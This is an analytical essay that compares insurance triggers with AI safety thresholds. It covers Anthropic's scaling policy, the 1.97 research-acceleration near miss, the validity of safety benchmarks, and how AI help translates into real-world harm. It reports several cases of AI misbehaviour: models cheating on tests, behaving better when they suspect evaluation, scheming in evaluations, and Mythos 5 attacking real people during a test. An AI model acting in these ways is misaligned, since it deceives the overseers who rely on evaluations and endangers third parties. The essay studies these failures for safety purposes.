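- **New weapons:** the model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon of this kind.
- **Sabotage:** people rely heavily on the system, and it has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
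- **Automated research:** AI can do the work of top research teams or dramatically accelerate it, which for now Anthropic assesses only for AI research itself.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) classes a model as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) defines "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and loss of control. The company sets alert thresholds for its tests so that it has warning before a model reaches one of these levels.

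Most of these thresholds are verbal descriptions. An agency can measure air pressure with an instrument, but someone has to judge whether a model would "significantly help" a student build a weapon. Anthropic dropped fixed tests in October 2024 on the grounds that they might overlook new risks (misses) or be too conservative (false alarms). It replaced them with a written argument about the model's abilities, which can follow the target harm more closely but is harder for outsiders to check.

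Anthropic has also loosened the response. According to GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company will not commit to following unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

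Most of Anthropic's thresholds now have neither a fully measurable condition nor a fully fixed response. One remaining fixed response is that at least one outside reviewer must examine the full risk report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version has significant redactions.

### Trading misses for false alarms

Where a threshold does use a number, moving it reduces one kind of error and increases the other. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose that harmless models average 40 on a test and dangerous ones average 60, and that scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. As before, 100 of 10,000 models are dangerous, and acting on an alarm costs $20 million and averts the harm.

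| Threshold | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Average cost per model, $1 billion at stake | Average cost per model, $10 billion at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **40** | 2 | 4,950 | $10.3 million | $12.4 million |
| **45** | 7 | 3,055 | $7.0 million | $13.0 million |
| **50** | 16 | 1,571 | $4.9 million | $19.2 million |
| **55** | 31 | 661 | $4.5 million | $32.3 million |
| **60** | 50 | 225 | $5.6 million | $50.6 million |

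The costs include the delays and the harm from misses. Raising the threshold from 50 to 55 avoids 910 false alarms but adds 15 misses, which is slightly worthwhile if each miss causes $1 billion in harm and a serious mistake if each causes $10 billion.

The best threshold is the score at which acting is only just worthwhile. At exactly that score, the chance of danger equals the cost of acting divided by the harm averted. If acting would avert $1 billion of harm, this ratio is 2 per cent and the threshold is 53.5. If it would avert $10 billion, the ratio is 0.2 per cent and the threshold falls to 41.9.

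This rule applies to a model exactly at the threshold, but it is easy to apply it by mistake to the average of all models above the threshold. With the threshold at 53.5, a model exactly on it has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, while the average for models above it is 7.8 per cent. A regulator who lowered the threshold until that average reached 2 per cent would end up near 40. That would more than double the cost per model, because most of the extra alarms would not be worth acting on.

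### Safety margins

A margin places the working threshold below the level that matters, partly to allow for measurement error. If the errors are symmetrical, a model whose true ability is exactly at the dangerous level will score below that level about half the time. If they also follow a bell curve, setting the threshold 1.64 standard deviations lower cuts the chance of missing such a model to 5 per cent. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms, as the table shows.

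The other reason is that models improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently it is used. Full tests were due after every fourfold increase, so the effective compute of a model that had only just passed could grow fourfold before the next test, leaving a factor of 1.5 for error. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If progress became twice as fast, as the policy defines it, growth would be 81-fold a year and the buffer would last about five months.

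Anthropic dropped the figure for its safety buffer in October 2024. It admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The next version of the policy called for an argument that a model was far enough from a threshold, and the 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* still used the phrase "sufficiently far away". Leaving out the number avoids false precision, but it gives outsiders no way to check the margin.

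In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but found that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Doing an easy part of the response early, as with these reports, is another way to add margin without measuring how close a model is to the threshold.

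### A near miss at 1.97

When a response is all-or-nothing, small errors near the threshold have large consequences. Niakh describes this problem in index insurance. Above the threshold, a producer receives a payout equal to the average loss for that reading and bears only the difference from its own loss, but below it the producer bears the whole loss. Hurricane Beryl fell just short of such a threshold in Jamaica.

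Anthropic's automated-research threshold has also produced a near miss. The threshold is met if AI can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to bring further acceleration. Doubling means making two years of baseline progress in one. Progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help.

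In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version of the report and, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic privately thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

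METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote in November that she thought they had. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public evidence.

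The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 per cent, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. If the 1.97 estimate had a standard error of 0.2 (an invented figure), the chance that the true value was above 2 would be about 44 per cent. More data might not settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

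The definition also changed. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. In July it excluded cases where AI tools had made progress much faster than it would have been without them but the overall pace was steady or slowing. That revision fits the target harm, the start of runaway self-improvement, but the parties to a catastrophe bond would not expect the sponsor to redraft the trigger during the bond's term.

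On 10 November Anthropic declared in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the company may "observe or expect" a doubling. Zinner points out that benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so waiting for them can make the decision late. A forecast allows an earlier decision but is harder to verify, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from communicating the forecasts for future models.

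The declaration had no single automatic consequence. The policy lists plans for this stage, including comprehensive logs of AI development and stronger security research. Anthropic was still evaluating the implications when it filed the prospectus. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace with development. Anthropic had already clarified in April that it was free to pause whether or not its policy required a pause.

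Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. Such limits would need an agreed measure of speed. If the measure had a single cut-off, a reading of 1.97 would cause the same argument with more at stake, and developers would have a reason to stay just below the limit. Anthropic's policy suggests a partial remedy, which is to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

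### How large the response should be

If a response can vary in size, someone has to decide how large it should be for each trigger reading. *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* answers this question for insurance payouts. It measures basis risk by the square of the gap between loss and payment, so one large gap counts for more than several small ones with the same total. It can also weight underpayment more heavily than overpayment.

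For a given trigger with a single fixed payment, the best payment is an expectile of the loss, calculated only over cases where the trigger is met. An expectile is a weighted version of the average. If S is the loss and γ is a number between 0 and 1, the expectile is the payment y that satisfies

γ × E[(S − y)⁺] = (1 − γ) × E[(y − S)⁺].

E stands for the average, and the plus sign means negative values count as zero. The left side is the average underpayment and the right side is the average overpayment, each multiplied by its own weight. When γ is one half, y is the average loss.

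Suppose that once the trigger is met, the loss is 100 with probability 0.2 and zero otherwise. A payment of y falls short by 100 − y in a fifth of cases and is too large by y in the rest. If squared underpayments weigh w times as much as squared overpayments, the average penalty is

0.2w(100 − y)² + 0.8y².

This is smallest where its slope is zero, at 0.2w(100 − y) = 0.8y, which gives

y = 20w / (0.2w + 0.8).

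With equal weights (w = 1), the best payment is 20. With w = 9 (γ = 0.9), the best payment rises to 180/2.6, or about 69. When w = 9, the penalty is 11,840 for a payment of 20, about 5,540 for a payment of 69 and 8,000 for the full payment of 100.

The weights are easy to misread because the paper applies them to the gap before squaring it. Weighting underpayment three to one over overpayment becomes nine to one after squaring, which gives the payment of 69. Starting with nine to one would give 81 to one after squaring, and a payment of about 95.

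The intermediate payment of 69 also depends on squaring the gap between payment and loss. The loss in this example is always 0 or 100, so a payment of 69 is wrong every time. If the penalty were proportional to the gap, the best payment would be zero for any weight below four and 100 for any weight above it. A graded safeguard has the same justification as a graded payout only if large gaps in protection are disproportionately worse than small ones. This seems reasonable for harms that could overwhelm the people trying to contain them, but the mathematics doesn't establish it.

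When the payment can vary with the index, the same rule applies separately at each reading. For a possible loss of 100, the best payments are:

| Chance of loss at this reading | Best payment, equal weights | Best payment, squared underpayment weighted nine times |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 5 | 32 |
| **20%** | 20 | 69 |
| **60%** | 60 | 93 |

A strong dislike of underpayment causes the largest proportional increase in the response at low readings, where an all-or-nothing rule would usually provide nothing. The payment schedule should also depend on how informative the index is. The paper simulates 50 farms insured on their combined harvest and compares the farms whose yields follow that total most and least closely. As the total falls, the best payment rises far more steeply for the closely matched farm. By the same logic, a weak index such as training compute should change the strength of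 a safeguard only gradually, while a test closely tied to the harm can justify a sharper change.

The result relies on squared gaps, so it requires losses with a finite variance, which losses with no natural ceiling may not have. For heavy-tailed losses, where rare extremes dominate the total, the paper recommends combining index cover with insurance on actual losses rather than relying on index cover alone. The worst harms from AI may well be heavy-tailed, but insurance that pays after the event is a poor supplement for harms that nobody could repair.

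Even the best payment leaves some mismatch. With equal weights, the remaining mismatch is proportional to the variance of losses when the trigger is met plus the average squared loss when it is not, each multiplied by the probability of that case. Suppose that the trigger is met 10 per cent of the time and that a loss of 100 has a probability of 0.2 when it is met and 0.02 when it is not. The two terms are then 160 and 180, so more than half of the remaining mismatch comes from losses that occur without the trigger being met. Reducing that part requires a better index or a lower threshold, because adjusting the payment does not affect it.

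## The first source of mismatch: whether a test measures what it names

A test score can stand in for harm only if it reflects what a model can do or tends to do, and that ability or tendency then causes harm. AI tests often fail to meet the first condition, while rainfall insurance has little trouble with it because a working gauge does measure rain.

### From a score to a claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, distinguish a criterion, which a test can measure directly, from a construct, which it can't. Accuracy at arithmetic is a criterion, while intelligence, deceptiveness and most of the other properties mentioned in safety rules are constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. It depends on the claim as well as the test, so the same score can support a modest claim but not a grand one.

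One example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65 per cent of them correctly. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions of this kind. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer specialist questions in general, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It falls well short of showing that the model has graduate-level reasoning ability.

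Safety triggers tend to rely on broad claims about what a test score means. A regulator wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon, while the test may record only whether the model picked the right answers to virology questions.

Whether a faulty test causes misses or false alarms depends on whether high or low scores set off the trigger. High scores do in a test of dangerous ability, while low scores do in a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

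| Fault | Test of dangerous ability | Test of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **The test leaves out some dangers** | Miss | Miss |
| **Test items leak into the training data** | False alarm | Miss |
| **The grader is too strict** | Miss | False alarm |
| **The testers don't try hard enough** | Miss | Miss |
| **The model suspects a test and behaves more cautiously** | Miss | Miss |

These are the usual directions, though a lenient grader would reverse the one in the third row. Eight of the ten entries are misses, so we have no reason to expect the faults to cancel out.

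### What safety tests leave out

A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a rule for scoring them. For *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks for AI safety. They coded each one by hand for the risks it looks for, the way it quantifies them and the way it connects its measurements to the world. They sorted the risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them:

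| Risks the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Known and understood** | 170 | 81% |
| **Known but not yet well understood** | 33 | 16% |
| **Documented in other research but neglected in safety testing** | 5 | 2% |
| **Unforeseen** | 2 | 1% |

A typical benchmark in the first group tries a fixed list of jailbreaks. Benchmarks in the second group search for new versions of a familiar problem, for instance by automatically varying the prompts. Unsurprisingly, few look for unforeseen risks, since nobody can write questions about a danger that nobody has thought of. But a pass misleads people when they read it as evidence about every danger, and only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

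The scoring is also crude. For 166 benchmarks (79 per cent), the main or only measure is a pass-or-fail rate, which counts a mild insult and a working recipe for a poison as one failure each. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they chose. 143 benchmarks (68 per cent) test a model with isolated exchanges, although people hold long conversations with models and give them tasks with many steps.

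Yu and colleagues call the result a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because researchers first turn safety into a set of prompts, then turn the responses into a number. They also caution that their counts show trends rather than exact quantities. The review gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as one that every developer runs, and it leaves out the tests that companies keep private.

Narrow coverage makes a trigger miss more dangerous models. The invented test described earlier raised an alarm for 80 of 100 dangerous models and for 10 per cent of harmless ones. If 30 of those 100 are dangerous in a way the test does not cover, it flags them only as often as it flags harmless models. It then catches 56 of the other 70 and 3 of the 30, so the number of misses rises from 20 to 41. Even if it caught all 70, it would still miss 27 of the 30.

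### One score for several behaviours

A benchmark can also cover too much under one name. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is a single thing that a test could measure. They began with four sets of test items that all seem to measure this tendency, taken from the public leaderboard HELM Safety. The average pass rate on three of them was 92 to 94 per cent. Almost every model passed almost every item, so the scores barely distinguished the models, a condition known as saturation.

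That left HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67 per cent. Stewart and colleagues used the results of 81 models on 398 items: 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 set in a longer passage of context, and 100 to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models had graded every response, and the audit counted a pass only when both gave full marks.

The first test of validity was whether a single tendency explains which models pass which items. If it does, one number for each model, together with the characteristics of each item, should be enough to predict the results. The auditors hid a fifth of the results, predicted them from the rest, and repeated this for five different splits of the data. They measured the error by log-loss, which is lower for better predictions and is 0.69 if every outcome is given a 50% chance. The last column below converts log-loss into the average probability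 (strictly, the geometric mean) that the predictions gave to the actual results.

| Tendencies assumed | Log-loss | Average probability given to the true result |
|---|---|---|
| **One, basic version** | 0.470 | 63% |
| **One, best version** | 0.322 | 72% |
| **Three, one for each type of request** | 0.258 | 77% |
| **Seven, one for each subject of harm** | 0.255 | 77% |

Using three tendencies instead of one improved prediction in all five splits. The copyright items differed most from the rest, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether a model memorised it in training rather than on a disposition to refuse. Without those items, separating direct from contextual requests still helped, but log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the average probability assigned to the actual outcome by about one percentage point. A single score would therefore be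 a tolerable approximation for the other 298 items, but including the copyright items in that score is harder to justify.

The second test of validity checked whether models with the same overall tendency to refuse had the same chance of passing any given item, as they should, whichever company built them. The audit compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of similar overall refusal ability and found 13 items on which the two companies' models still differed. When it instead matched the models on their results for the same type of request, only one such item remained. A second statistical method found 17 items with the first way of matching and 2 with the second. Most of the apparent difference between the companies may therefore come from adding unlike items together.

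This second result is less certain. Matching models on a narrower set of items can hide a real difference between developers, and models from one company share so much of their training that 11 of them count as fewer than 11 independent cases. Both tests also depend on the leaderboard's grading method, which differs from HarmBench's original one.

The mix of subjects in a test matters a good deal for a trigger. HarmBench has 56 items on chemical and biological harm. A model that failed all of them and passed everything else would score 86 per cent, while a model that failed only the copyright items would score 75 per cent. A trigger for weapons risk based on the total score would flag the wrong model first. Real models are less lopsided, because results on the subjects other than copyright generally rise and fall together, with correlations often between 0.65 and 0.85. Still, such a trigger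 would do better to use only the 56 relevant items, although the score would be noisier. At a pass rate of 67 per cent, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points with 398 items and 6.3 with 56.

### Leaked answers and wrong marks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects. The model reads a description of a fault and writes a fix. Hidden automatic tests then check whether the fix works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after software engineers had removed problems that had bad tests, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons.

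Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. For example, one problem described a single fault, but its tests covered three.

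The 59.4 per cent error rate applies only to the hard problems the audit selected, not to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the 500, and the best models were failing only 19.1 per cent at the time. Faulty marking may therefore explain much of the gap between those models' scores and a perfect score.

Some models nevertheless solved problems that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and in one case its reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for at least some problems, so they had seen those problems in training. Such contamination is hard to avoid when the problems and their solutions are public.

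Strict marking understated the models' ability, and leaked solutions overstated it. The two errors partly offset each other in the total, but nobody knows by how much, and the balance may differ between models. Automatic grading can also be too generous when a model finds a shortcut. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and that all five cheated.

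For many safety tests, no program can check the answer, so people have to decide what counts as harm. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which responses were harmful. He ran repeated training sessions to get his raters to agree. Another developer thought the disagreement was real and that a benchmark should record it. If she is right, a single pass mark hides a decision about whose judgement to use.

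The same interviews suggest that published benchmarks get little upkeep. One developer considered a prompt valid only until somebody shared it, and he gave each of his datasets an expiry date. The other four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and did not plan to, partly because of the cost and partly because they rarely heard whether anyone used them. Those in industry relied on internal red-teaming, user logs and feedback for their own safety evaluations instead of published benchmarks. The researchers interviewed only five people, whom they recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media, so the interviews can't establish how common any of this is. They still give a regulator reason to be wary of writing a particular public benchmark into law without paying someone to maintain it.

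### How hard the testers try

A test of dangerous ability has to draw out the most a model can do, because a determined criminal will try to do the same. Researchers call this elicitation. The result depends heavily on the number of attempts and on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

The number of attempts a tester allows can change the result. If a model succeeds at a task 5 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5 per cent for one attempt, 40 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred. The same model would seem nearly harmless to a tester who reports one attempt and reliably dangerous to a tester who reports a hundred. The right number depends on the threat. Somebody writing an attack program can try each version and keep the one that works, but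 somebody following instructions for a biological weapon may have no easy way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

Test results also depend on the scaffold. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* reports that in one study, a single change of scaffold raised the measured rate of scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) from 0 to 59 per cent. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a jump in scores around that date need not mean that the models improved. A threshold based on a score has to specify the testing effort, just as a trigger based on jailbreaks does.

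### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Capable models increasingly have it, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) says OpenAI reports the same of its own newer models. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has the chance to do otherwise. The highest figure so far comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

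A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and may not act on the suspicion, so 96 per cent of the results are not necessarily wrong. How reliable the score is also depends on how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use and how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. A model that suspects a test everywhere would behave in use much as it does in tests. If the suspicion doesn't change the model's behaviour, the score is as reliable as it would be without that awareness.

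What the figure does imply is that the evaluation contains very little evidence about how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. The observed rate of bad behaviour is a weighted average:

observed rate = 0.96 × rate when suspicious + 0.04 × rate when unsuspecting.

Suppose the observed rate of bad behaviour is 1 per cent (an invented figure). If suspicion makes no difference, the rate when the model is unsuspecting is also 1 per cent. But if all the bad behaviour occurred in the 4 per cent of cases without suspicion, the unsuspecting rate is 25 per cent. Only separate results for the two groups could distinguish these possibilities. Even then, the unsuspecting group is small, and it may include cases where the model noticed the test without showing it in its written reasoning.

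There is not much public evidence about the size of the effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a different Anthropic measure, based on tools that read a model's internal states. By that measure, awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, against 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether, or by how much, this awareness made those choices better or worse. The 43 and the 96 per cent measure different things, so neither corrects the other.

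One small experiment suggests how large the mismatch could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1 the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. If the difference for Fable 5.2 carried over to real use, a test that the model recognised would understate the problem by a factor of about five. That is far from certain, because the experiment took a couple of days, the comparison comes from a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The model may also have taken the added sentence as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome, which is different from suspecting by itself that it is being tested.

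Anthropic and UK AISI both found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing the test. Both explanations could be true, and the scores alone can't separate them.

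A model's awareness that it is being tested does much less to excuse a bad result. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real, uninvolved people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

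Passes and failures therefore deserve different weights. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for developers, points out that a model able to deceive and to recognise tests could appear benign in an evaluation and act differently afterwards. A clean result needs an argument that the model would have done the same outside the test. For example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage when four leading models assisted with simulated safety research. That is reassuring to the extent that the models believed the work was real or would have behaved the same either way.

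### Ranking models and ruling out danger

Defenders of imperfect tests can accept most of this and still find two uses for them. The more modest use is to rank models. A fault that affects every model equally leaves their order unchanged, so a benchmark with some impossible problems can still show which model programs better. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can rank models by overall safety, which is enough for some purposes. On HarmBench, models available only through their developers' services averaged 78 per cent, against 51 per cent for models with downloadable weights, a gap that only a very unusual set of faults could reverse.

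Finer rankings are much less reliable. A model can rank higher because it saw more leaked items or is better at spotting a test, and saturation brings the top scores closer together. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, and a review of 445 benchmark papers in which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. With 398 items and a pass rate of 67 per cent, two models' scores would need to differ by about 6.5 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, assuming their errors are independent.

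A trigger also requires knowing how dangerous a model is, not just how it ranks, because all the models on a list may be dangerous, or none may be. A rain gauge that always reads 10 millimetres low still ranks the years correctly, and an insurer who knows about the error can lower the threshold by 10 millimetres. With AI tests, the size of the error is usually unknown and varies between models, so no single correction will work. A ranking is more useful for deciding which models to examine first.

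The second use, ruling out danger, is more valuable. If a model can't do an easy task that an attack requires, it can't carry out the attack, however badly the test measures harder skills. In another invented case, one model in a hundred is dangerous, and 40 per cent of harmless models fail the easy task but only 1 per cent of dangerous ones do. A failure then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 1 per cent to 0.025 per cent, while a pass raises it only to 1.6 per cent.

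But how much a model's failure should reassure us depends on how carefully the model was tested. If careless testing makes 20 per cent of dangerous models fail as well, a failure leaves a 0.5 per cent chance of danger. In the earlier example, where a $20 million delay could avert $10 billion of harm, the delay was worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeded 0.2 per cent. A failure on the careful test would therefore justify skipping the delay, but the same result on the careless test would not.

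A model's failure is also no evidence about its ability if the task was broken, as most of the SWE-bench problems that OpenAI audited were. UK AISI once set a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, and the model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert. A tester who wants to rule out danger should therefore check that a skilled person or a stronger model can complete the task, that the tested model had every reasonable aid, and that it was trying.

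Even a sound all-clear of this kind can become outdated as models improve. Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR evaluators Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason might not apply to a more capable model, even if the test stayed the same.

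## The second source of mismatch: from what a model can do to harm in the world

Even if a test measured a dangerous ability without error, harm would still depend on whether anyone tried to use that ability, what else they needed, whether the developer's safeguards failed and whether defenders responded in time.

### The chain from ability to harm

For deliberate misuse, the expected number of harmful attacks a year is a product:

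harmful attacks = N × P(R) × P(S | R) × P(C | R, S) × P(D | R, S, C)

N is the number of people who try. R means that the attacker has everything else the attack needs, such as materials, money and practical skill. S means that the safeguards fail and the model helps. C means that the help is good enough to make the attack work, and it is the only term that a capability test gives evidence about. D means that defenders do not respond in time. The vertical bar means "given", so P(S | R) is the chance that the safeguards fail against an attacker who has the other resources.

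With invented numbers, the chain might look like this:

| Link | Value | Attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| **People who try** | 1,000 a year | 1,000 |
| **They have the other resources** | 2% | 20 |
| **The safeguards fail** | 10% | 2 |
| **The model's help is good enough** | 80% | 1.6 |
| **Defenders do not respond in time** | 25% | 0.4 |

The result is 0.4 harmful attacks a year, or two every five years. If the model improved until its help was always good enough, the total would rise only to 0.5. If every attacker had the other resources, it would rise to 20. Raising a link's probability from x can multiply the total by at most 1/x, so the link with the lowest probability (here the 2 per cent) can increase it the most.

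The model is sometimes the weakest link. If its help were good enough only 0.1 per cent of the time, these attackers would succeed about once in 2,000 years, and raising that rate to 80 per cent would lead to 800 times as much harm. A capability trigger therefore works best while ability is what attackers lack. Once models are good enough, most further changes in risk come from links the test does not measure.

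Filling in the chain with averages is risky. The 20 people who have the other resources are probably more skilled than the other 980, and may also be better at getting past safeguards. If the safeguards fail against half of them, instead of the average 10 per cent, the total is 2 attacks a year instead of 0.4. AI can also affect several links at once. A model that doubled the probability of three links would multiply the harm by eight, though each change might look modest by itself.

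When the response to a trigger is a safeguard, the trigger should predict the total harm without safeguards, which is 4 attacks a year by these numbers, not 0.4.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on how much of a model's ability its users can put into practice comes from biology. METR (2026) recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That result did not show whether a beginner with such a model could do the laboratory work.

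Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers were off. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or written protocols. The staff who graded their samples did not know who had used AI.

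The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that together model making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, and they did so about six days sooner, but the difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance.

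Written tests with models of the same generation gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems from eight benchmarks, with or without AI. On one, the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI even outscored experts, 27.7 to 22.2 per cent, although the experts had at most half an hour for each question.

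The last column of the table is performance with AI divided by performance without it, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls the uplift ratio.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Virology Capabilities Test (written)** | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| **Growing cells (laboratory)** | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| **All three core tasks (laboratory)** | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

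Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate across all eight written benchmarks. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change if read as a ratio of accuracies. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly 3.4-fold.

The two studies used different people and different tasks, so the gap between their ratios is only a rough measure of how much is lost between written tests and laboratory work. Some of the loss happens before anyone enters a laboratory. On a written test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49 per cent, while novices with AI scored 25 per cent, even though they had access to better answers than they gave. In the laboratory, participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA work the models often gave wrong sequences and suggested the wrong reagents.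 Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a sample.

In one of the written tasks, a long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key research paper, and the advantage of AI disappeared. Participants scored 53 per cent with AI and 58 per cent without it. Supplying a missing resource may therefore reduce the benefit of AI, but the result is only suggestive because the models did not receive the paper and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions to participants.

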